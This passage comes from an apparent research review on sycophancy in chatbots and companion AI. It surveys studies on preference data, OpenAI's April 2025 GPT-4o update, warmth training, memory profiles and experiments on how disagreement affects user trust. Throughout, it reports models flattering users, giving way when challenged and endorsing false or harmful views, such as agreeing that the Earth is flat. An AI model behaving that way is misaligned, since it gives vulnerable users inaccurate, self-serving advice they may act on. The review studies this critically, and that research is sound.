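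Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that assistants of that time gave way very easily when challenged. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters.

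No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies more and more strongly with the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

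Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since checked three collections of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. In that one, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable reply in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between answers from different models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that people like flattery and so teach it to models.

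It may still be close to the truth for the kinds of conversations people have with a companion AI. When the user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, the largest for any kind of claim listed. In the older Anthropic data it was 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters mostly judge answers to their own questions, so they are the most like someone who has just asked a chatbot about a quarrel. Raters who judge a stranger's conversation have less reason to mind a correction.

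Companies also use AI models in place of human raters, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on twenty such sets of instructions, and separately on instructions favouring the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The difference was small, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce one, but it grew steadily during training.

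### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025, and all users had it by the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday the 27th the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

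The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the signals that OpenAI used as rewards in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test of each change by itself.

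Before releasing the new model, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

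A thumbs up records how a reply felt when the user read it. If the flattering reply persuades the woman to cut off her sister, she may give it a thumbs up that evening and regret the decision for years, but only the thumbs up reaches the training data. Cheng and colleagues, whose participants also rated flattering replies more highly, argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people coming back. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since OpenAI withdrew a model within days even though its test users had liked it. But that update was sycophantic enough for people to notice, and a milder version would have passed the same checks and might still be in use.

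### Training a model to be warm

Companies also train chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this affects how truthful they are, using five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained the five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

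The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was larger when the user sounded vulnerable or had already made a mistake.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
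|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. Expressions of closeness to the chatbot, however, did not significantly change the gap between the two models. That is mildly encouraging for companion AI, although a single affectionate sentence is a poor proxy for months of confiding in a chatbot.

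Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost some general knowledge. Warm training had apparently made the models more reluctant to contradict people rather than less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

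The experiment shows that a common and easy way of making a chatbot warm also makes it less accurate. It doesn't rule out a reply that is kind and also corrects the user, like the one the woman with the sister might receive, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their definition of warmth included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so some of the rewritten replies may have taught the models to approve of what users said as well as to speak more kindly. Most of their questions had factual answers, though they report early signs that the warm models also affirmed users more when giving personal advice.

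### What the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots store information about their users and add it to later conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the effect of this with 38 American college students. For two weeks the students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, all involving someone readers had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

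Each model answered with no background, then with a student's full chat history, and then with a short profile of the student drawn from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
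| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Llama became 15 points more sycophantic even after a long text unrelated to the user, so some of the effect on Llama comes from length alone.

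In the Penn State study, students talked only to GPT 4.1 Mini, and the researchers gave the conversation histories to the other models afterwards. The study compares answers with and without background, and doesn't measure change from the first week to the second. The university's summary, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, gives the mistaken impression that the researchers watched five chatbots grow more agreeable as conversations went on.

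Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction, using invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by seven points on average. It increased in all fourteen models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the person. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

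Memory could instead help a chatbot correct people. If the chatbot had a note that the woman fell out with her brother last year over something equally small, it would have a good reason to question her plan, as a friend who remembered this would. But these results suggest that many models use facts about a person to guess what that person would like to hear.

### Dedicated companion apps

None of these studies tested Replika, Character.AI or any other product sold as a companion. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many developers of companion apps to use training methods like theirs. If so, those apps probably have the same weakness, though the evidence for this is indirect.

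Companion apps are also designed to be warm, their users often tell them about feeling sad or lonely, and they may hold a lot of information about those users. Each of these features made at least some models less willing to disagree. The percentages should not be added together, though, because they come from different models and tests, and GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly responded to information about the user. A companion built on a model like these could be more candid than a general assistant built on one that is less willing to disagree.

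Companion apps would also be harder to test than assistants, since users often choose the companion's personality. Someone who has asked for a devoted boyfriend may get agreement because the role calls for it, and a researcher who opens a new account will meet a different character. Researchers would have to test companions that people have already shaped, with the companions' memories intact. Studies of general assistants have a similar gap. Anthropic scored conversations rather than long relationships, and the students in the two-week study mostly asked for practical help and information. Neither study measured how often a chatbot corrects someone who, like the woman with the sister, has confided in it for months.

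## Do people trust a chatbot less straight after it disagrees with them?

People usually trust a chatbot a little less straight after it disagrees with them on personal matters or matters of opinion. In studies that measured trust, they typically rated a disagreeing chatbot 6% to 12% lower than an agreeable one. On questions of fact, there is less evidence and it points the other way, because people relied less on a chatbot that agreed with all their guesses. Each experiment lasted a single session, so the results cover the first few minutes after a disagreement.

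### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, but they weren't told of that judgment. They read one reply, which told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, the live chat, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either the flattering or the disapproving version of GPT-4o, assigned at random.

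Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that, after the live chat, people rated the flattering version 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, people rated the flattering version 6% higher on both kinds of trust, and their likelihood of using it again was also 13% higher.

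Based on these percentages, people rated the disapproving version about 5 out of 7 on both kinds of trust, just after it had criticised them for eight rounds. The gap between the two groups, estimated from the confidence intervals, is about 0.3 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the flattered person would report more trust about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

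Flattery did more to people's view of the quarrel. After the live chat, flattered participants felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. In the imagined disputes, they felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make repairs. Participants in those experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. So people can trust a critical chatbot a little less and still take its point. (There was no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may be due to the flattery.)

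In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied who participants thought was advising them. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Believing this raised moral trust by 1.09 points, whereas being told they were in the right raised it by 0.68. But flattery distorted participants' judgement of the dispute about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

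A fairer test of correction than the live chat needs a chatbot that disagrees only when it has a reason to.

### A chatbot that puts accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026) came closer to this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which they call personas. Three had their own system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts, and the fourth was the unmodified model.

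The accuracy-first persona was told to judge claims on their merits, point out faulty reasoning, and keep to its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. It was also told to stay respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it. The mildly flattering persona was told to look for reasons the user might be right and to raise any concerns very gently. The strongly flattering one was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy and give way when users objected.

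Naveed and Fain put all four through published tests of sycophancy and knowledge.

| Persona | Accepts the user's assumptions | Clears both parties to the same dispute | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 20% | 19% | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Unprompted | 50% | 25% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mildly flattering | 59% | 41% | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly flattering | 72% | 63% | 8.7% | 53.6% |

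In the two-party test, Naveed and Fain gave the model each side's account of the same dispute and counted how often it told both sides they weren't at fault. If the woman and her sister each consulted the strongly flattering persona, it might well tell both they had done nothing wrong. The researchers also had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer, to see how well each persona stood by the correct one. The four personas did about equally well on plain questions, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way but had little effect on its knowledge.

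The unprompted model was already quite sycophantic. On questions with two possible answers, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. The accuracy-first persona agreed 54.8% of the time and the strongly flattering one 89.5%. When users said they liked a piece of work, the unprompted model increased its praise at least as readily as the flattering personas did.

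Naveed and Fain then asked 200 people to discuss three topics with one of the personas: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. The conversations averaged about three and a half exchanges per topic. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first persona and 4.26 for the unprompted model. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 and 4.41, respectively.

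After statistical adjustment, the accuracy-first persona scored 0.52 points lower than the unprompted model on trust (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78), 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.78 lower on respect. People also rated it below both flattering personas on satisfaction and respect. For trust, Naveed and Fain report a significant gap only between the accuracy-first persona and the unprompted model.

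As a share of the scale, this trust gap is about twice as large as the one in the live chats about quarrels, even though nobody instructed the accuracy-first persona to condemn anyone. I wouldn't make much of the comparison, because there were only about fifty people per persona and the true gap could be as small as a quarter of a point.

The low score for respect suggests that people disliked something about how the persona talked, despite its instructions to be respectful. Naveed and Fain changed the personas' tone and level of agreement at the same time, so they can't tell which of the two mattered.

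Participants in the study also had no way to benefit from the persona's accuracy. The topics were matters of opinion, and the accuracy scores came from separate tests that participants never saw. Naveed and Fain say that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. People gave lower ratings to a way of discussing politics that happens to go with better accuracy on those tests.

The accuracy-first persona may have made some people doubt their opinions. Participants were less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of their discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the unprompted model. However, the overall test for differences between personas fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between personas.

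In a second study, 198 other people did a more practical task. They drafted two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from a persona. People with the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words to their drafts, and those with the unprompted model added about nine. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Blunter feedback evidently isn't always more useful, and there may be little for it to improve in a simple email.

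### How much flattery do people want?

The flattering personas in Naveed and Fain's study scored no higher than the unprompted model on trust, respect or satisfaction, but people marked down the persona that flattered less than usual.

Hall and Hart found something similar in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. They asked 438 people to choose a romantic or other relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings. According to Jason Lee, who described the study for the Korean site Prism Agenda, people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. The default chatbot had a similar effect to the validating one.

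However, people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Lee gives only the direction of these differences, and none of his measures is a trust rating. Even so, people may credit a chatbot with teaching them something and still prefer to go back to a different one, which is roughly what we would expect if cognitive and affective trust diverged. Longer replies could also mean that people were defending themselves, so they aren't proof of better thinking.

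Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence that flattery works only up to a point. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a pool of thirty that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

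The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the participant's leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker (p below 0.10). Participants had a real incentive to answer truthfully about using it again, so this measure is more informative than a hypothetical question.

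Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. To check that their ordinary chatbot was typical, they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found its sycophancy was about average. They also cite an experiment on self-driving cars by Sun and Wang (2026), in which agreement raised trust when it came without flattery.

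OpenAI's test users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update before its release, so users may like a bit more flattery than the default, at least at first. Conlon and Schwardmann studied economic decisions, which are very different from personal matters such as a quarrel with a sister. They also didn't test a version that was less sycophantic than usual, so their results don't show how candour affects trust.

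Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots correct people to some extent while agreeing with them. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted first than if they decided alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The convergence was larger when the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments, and participants came away more confident in their decisions. But the study found no evidence that flattery made opposing arguments easier to accept.

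### Disagreement can look like bias

People may trust a disagreeing chatbot less because they think it is biased. In three experiments by Rathje and colleagues on conversations about politics, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Participants noticed the bias only when it went against them, although a chatbot that backs someone's politics regardless of the arguments is as one-sided as one that opposes them.

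People may treat their own opinion as the midpoint, in which case a chatbot has to share that opinion to seem neutral. This would explain why flattery raises ratings of integrity as well as warmth, and why Cheng and colleagues' participants saw the flattering model as objective. It would also mean that correcting people makes a chatbot seem less honest, even though a correction ought to demonstrate honesty.

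People who think a chatbot is biased can still be open to what it tells them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade participants of the opposite view, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

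This seems to be because people saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, many participants described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a position that no argument would change. People don't care much about when they exercise, so the woman with the sister would presumably argue more. Tomaino's account covers persuasion but not whether participants trusted the AI.

All these trust ratings were collected after a conversation and compared between groups. They show that people trust a disagreeing chatbot less than others trust an agreeable one, but not whether anyone's trust fell. A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, measured trust before and after the conversation. A chatbot respectfully challenged claims of election fraud with 15 adults, and invited another 10 to reconsider their favourite kind of music.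 The median change in trust in AI was zero in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but 15 people are far too few to rule out a fall as large as Naveed and Fain's results suggest.

### Questions that have a right answer

The main evidence against flattery comes from an older experiment on factual questions. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half the participants used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Participants guessed an answer, consulted the chatbot, and then gave a final answer, though they could skip the chatbot after the first question. Carro also told half of each group the correct answer after every question.

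Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 (94%) used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the flattering version. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust rose in the standard group and fell in the flattering group, in each case by less than a point on a five-point scale.

Carro concludes that flattery reduced trust in the chatbot whether or not people could check its answers. Her questionnaire results only partly support this. Among people who used the flattering version, trust fell significantly for those who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26). With only about 25 people in each group, the second result doesn't show that trust held steady. Carro also didn't test whether the two groups differed, so the questionnaire results don't show whether seeing the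 correct answers made a difference.

People's behaviour supports Carro better. Sixteen of the people who never saw the correct answers followed the flattering chatbot throughout, as did thirteen of those who saw them. If the two halves were equal, those are 64% and 52%, both well below the 94% in the standard group. Even without the correct answers to check against, fifteen of the sixteen said afterwards that the chatbot's answers were not reliable or accurate, and twelve attributed this to its habit of agreeing with them.

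Participants could hardly have missed the flattery, which Carro describes as highly exaggerated. Carro says this makes it hard to know whether people disliked the tone or the substance. A chatbot that flattered more subtly might have kept their trust until someone told them the answers. Many participants also treated the behaviour as a fault in that particular chatbot. In the flattering group, 38% said they would keep using language models under different conditions, for example with the standard ChatGPT.

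I have two further doubts about the 58%. One is that following a chatbot that agrees with you may not show trust. A participant who guessed May, heard that May was right and answered May counts as trusting the chatbot, though she might have answered May anyway. Someone who stopped consulting it may have seen no point in asking, since it would only repeat her guess. She could therefore have skipped it because she thought it was useless, which is related to distrust but milder.

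The other doubt is about the sample, because Carro excluded 70 people, or 41% of those who took part. Some had not followed instructions, but she also excluded people in the flattering group if their chatbot malfunctioned and put accuracy first. This second kind of exclusion applied to only one group and happened after she had divided the participants, so it could make the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the treatment. It also meant that the people left in the flattering group had used a chatbot that flattered more consistently than an ordinary product would.

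So the experiment is good evidence that people will abandon a blatant flatterer when they want a correct answer, but it is weak evidence about mild flattery and doesn't involve personal advice.

### When the correction is wrong

A chatbot that corrects people will sometimes be mistaken. In Naveed and Fain's tests, even the accuracy-first persona ended with the wrong answer about 18% of the time. It was instructed to maintain its position, so some users would presumably hear it defend an error.

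Wrong answers in general reduce trust. Carro cites several studies that found this. In one, by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), wrong answers paired with misleading signals of the AI's confidence severely damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. But those studies are from 2023 and 2024, and getting a question wrong is different from wrongly telling someone that they are wrong, which can also insult them. A direct test would randomly vary whether the correction was right, and none of the experiments described here did that.

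The closest we have to recent evidence comes from comparing two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In the imagined disputes, forum users had judged the person to be at fault, so the disapproving reply matched outside opinion. In the live chats, the chatbot disapproved of whatever the participant had done, so some of its criticism must have been unfair. If people were good at spotting unfair criticism, we would expect a larger gap in trust between flattery and disapproval in the live chats, but the gap was no larger. For moral trust, it was 0.61 points in one of the imagined-dispute experiments and 0.45 in the live chats, and the gaps in performance trust were nearly identical (0.47 and 0.43).

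The two experiments differ in other ways, such as whose conflict it was and how long the conversation lasted, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that people have no good way to check a verdict on their behaviour and react mainly to whether it goes against them.

People could spot a chatbot's mistake about facts they know. If the chatbot tells the woman that her sister has never forgotten her birthday before, and she remembers three other times, she has good reason to doubt the rest of its advice. A companion AI is likely to make this kind of mistake when it fills in gaps in what the user has told it. Asking about the earlier birthdays first would be safer.

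### Why personal advice may reward flattery

Even a rational user should trust a chatbot a little less when it disagrees with something she is fairly sure of. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she is right to cut off her sister. She thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge of such questions, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time.

If a user thinks she is wrong 20% of the time, she would expect a good judge to disagree with her 26% of the time, because it would disagree in 90% of the cases where she is wrong and 10% of the cases where she is right. A poor judge would disagree half the time. If she initially thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good or poor judge, its disagreement lowers her estimate that it is a good one from 50% to 34% (26 / (26 + 50)), while agreement raises it to 60%.

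She should revise these figures again if she ever learns who was right.

| What the chatbot did | Chance it is a good judge, before she knows who was right | If she turns out to be wrong | If she turns out to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 34% | 64% | 17% |
| Agreed | 60% | 17% | 64% |

Until a user knows who was right, she trusts a chatbot that agrees with her 26 points more than one that disagrees. If she finds out that she was wrong, she trusts the one that disagreed 47 points more. A mistaken correction lowers her trust as much as flattery that she has seen through. The initial loss of trust from disagreement depends on how sure she is of her plan, and there would be none if she were evenly torn.

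This is only an illustration, and it assumes she takes agreement as an honest opinion. If she knew the chatbot agreed with everyone, she would learn nothing from its agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann think something like this happened in their experiment, where users seem to have allowed for the usual amount of sycophancy and still learned from the chatbot. People discussing their quarrels may be worse at allowing for sycophancy.

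People can learn the answer to a factual question within seconds, as half of Carro's participants did. In personal matters they may never get one, which makes it hard for them to tell when a chatbot is flattering them, as Cheng and colleagues point out. If the woman cuts off her sister, she will never know how the next few years would have gone otherwise. She may also lose touch with the one person who could tell her that the birthday card got lost in the post.

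Some people act on this sort of advice. Lee cites an October 2026 survey by South Korea's health ministry and a state research institute. Of the 1,019 respondents, all of whom had used generative AI in the past month, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. Most of them will struggle to tell whether the advice was good.

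The lack of feedback probably doesn't fully explain the difference between factual and personal questions. Carro's participants wanted a correct answer, whereas someone describing a quarrel may mostly want support. Being wrong about a historical fact also doesn't reflect on how someone treats their family. Carro also used cruder flattery and mainly measured what people did, while most of the other researchers relied on ratings.

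Researchers could separate these explanations by letting some participants learn the truth about a personal matter. The Reddit disputes would suit this because each comes with a verdict. After the chatbot replies, researchers could show half the participants the forum's verdict and then measure trust again. If people trust the flattering chatbot more because they get no feedback, its lead should shrink or reverse among those who see the verdict. Cheng and colleagues suspect that preferences would shift once people could see the flattery, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. If people still prefer the flattering chatbot after seeing the verdict, they want something from it other than good judgement.

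## Is trust lost through the disagreement or through the way it is put?

Trust is probably lost through both, but many experiments change the two together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. When researchers kept a critical verdict fixed and changed only its wording, readers preferred the more considerate version, though only slightly if the original was already polite. If the wording is too soft, readers may not notice the correction at all.

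### Agreement and warmth usually change together

The flattering reply and the blunt correction differ in both verdict and tone, so comparing them can't show which one affects trust. A full test would also need the warm correction and a cold endorsement of the woman's plan, such as "Cut her off. You don't need her." Lower ratings for both cold replies would point to tone as the problem, while lower ratings for both corrections would point to disagreement.

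In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels, from critical to extravagantly flattering. Trust rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the flattery increased. But Yu and Rau designed the critical replies to sound "corrective" and "challenging", and the mildly affirming ones to sound polite and a little warm. Readers may have trusted the critical replies less because of their tone, their verdict or both.

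People also rated the critical replies as the least warm, which suggests that trust was lost through tone, although people may hear any disagreement as cold. In conflicts about personal relationships, the most flattering replies seemed warmer than the next most flattering ones. People confiding in a companion AI may therefore tolerate more flattery than people asking about work.

### Praise and agreement, varied separately

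Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated disagreement from the way it is put. They assigned 224 Americans to chat about self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Every version began by describing the cars' benefits and drawbacks and asking for the user's opinion. Two "adaptive" versions then argued only for the user's side, while the two "consistent" versions kept giving both sides. One of each kind praised the user with phrases like "That's an excellent point!", and the other two stayed professional and avoided praise.

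Afterwards participants rated how authentic the chatbot was, using items about whether it seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. When the chatbot praised them, it scored 4.03 out of 7 if it kept a balanced view and 3.55 if it adapted to their views. Without praise, it scored higher if it adapted (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). People seem to have become suspicious when a chatbot both praised them and took their side, but accepted agreement alone as sincere. Agreement without praise is therefore the more dangerous kind of sycophancy, because people are less likely to notice it.

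The interaction is small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings (p = 0.033). Sun and Wang call the 0.48-point gap with praise significant, but their standard errors suggest that neither gap would be statistically significant on its own. Participants also hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising versions 4.97 for being complimentary and the others 4.81.

Sun and Wang then estimated how stance and tone might affect trust through feelings of reactance (irritation at being steered), authenticity, and social presence (the sense of dealing with a person). The table gives the estimated effects in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

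| Feeling | Change in the chatbot | Effect on cognitive trust | Effect on affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reactance | Adapts instead of giving both sides | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Authenticity | Adapts instead of giving both sides | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| More social presence | Praises instead of staying neutral | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) |

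Chatbots that gave both sides provoked more reactance than those that adapted (2.75 against 2.09), and people who felt more reactance rated the chatbot as less competent and reliable. This effect did not clearly extend to affective trust, where the interval includes zero. Praise made the chatbot seem more like a person, which was associated with higher trust of both kinds, especially affective trust. Authenticity made no difference on average because its effects with and without praise were opposite. When Sun and Wang allowed for this, adapting increased both kinds of trust less if it came with praise.

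If these estimates are right, a companion AI that disagrees warmly could keep most of its users' affection and lose mainly some of their confidence in its judgement. That is a lot to conclude from one experiment. Participants rated their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so distrust may have caused the irritation rather than the reverse. Sun and Wang also describe the affective-trust estimate for reactance as significant, but its figures are almost identical to those for authenticity, so there may be a copying error.

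The consistent chatbot also didn't correct anyone. It told someone who thought self-driving cars were dangerous that the cars have both risks and benefits, which is closer to the neutral reply about the sister than to either correction. Even this balanced reply irritated people more than agreement did, so telling them they are wrong would presumably irritate them still more.

### The same verdict in different words

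Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested actual criticism. They collected 100 replies to Reddit disputes, half written by people and half by chatbots. Every reply told the poster that they were in the wrong. Language models rewrote each one to be more receptive, which meant engaging with the poster's point of view while keeping the verdict. Then 200 people each compared five originals with their rewrites, shown side by side without labels.

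The rewrites of human comments scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, while the rewrites of chatbot replies scored only 0.13 points higher. Participants also thought the person would be more likely to listen to the rewrites, and they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote them, but these preferences were much weaker for chatbot replies. The preference for rewrites of human comments held among participants who thought the person was in the wrong, so sympathy for the person doesn't explain it.

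The smaller figure is a better estimate of how much a companion AI could gain from softer wording. An AI model rewrote the human comments, so it may have improved their fluency as well as their tone, whereas each chatbot rewrote its own replies. The chatbots were also already more courteous than Reddit commenters, and the more receptive an original was, the less people preferred its rewrite. If a chatbot is already polite, more politeness probably restores little of the trust it loses by disagreeing.

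However, everyone in this experiment was a bystander, and none of the three questions was about trust. Someone who has just been told she is wrong may react more strongly to the wording than a bystander would, or may be too annoyed by the disagreement itself to care how it was worded.

Isley and colleagues measured receptiveness using 2,860 texts that people had already rated for it. A language model scored each text from 0 to 4 on ten features, and a regression estimated how much the human rating rose or fell with each extra point on a feature.

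| Feature | How it might sound in the sister case | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you think happened?" | +0.179 |
| Acknowledging her view | "I can see why it felt as if she'd stopped caring." | +0.130 |
| Naming common ground | "I agree that she should have called." | +0.117 |
| Hedging | "From what you've told me, it seems too soon." | +0.107 |
| Stating a constructive aim | "Let's find a way to tell her how much it hurt." | +0.042 |
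| Open disagreement | "I disagree with this plan." | −0.084 |
| Flat rejection | "No, that isn't true." | −0.103 |
| Belittling word | "You're just sulking." | −0.118 |
| Cross-examination | "How can you drop your own sister over a birthday?" | −0.122 |
| Contempt | "What a childish idea." | −0.351 |

Open disagreement lowers the receptiveness score the least of the five negative features. At full strength it subtracts 0.34 (4 × 0.084), which is less than the 0.39 that three points of acknowledgement add (3 × 0.130). A single point of contempt lowers the score slightly more than the strongest possible disagreement does. Questions can raise or lower it, depending on whether they invite an answer or try to win the argument. The weights are rough, since the scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48. The scores also measure how receptive a text sounds, not how much anyone trusts its author.

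### Orders, suggestions and sympathy

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine two situations in which they were about to do something unwise. In one, they had high blood pressure, had decided to eat better, and were about to order fast food. A chatbot corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version made a suggestion, sometimes beginning "I respect your choice, but have you considered". The third version blurted out its disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself.

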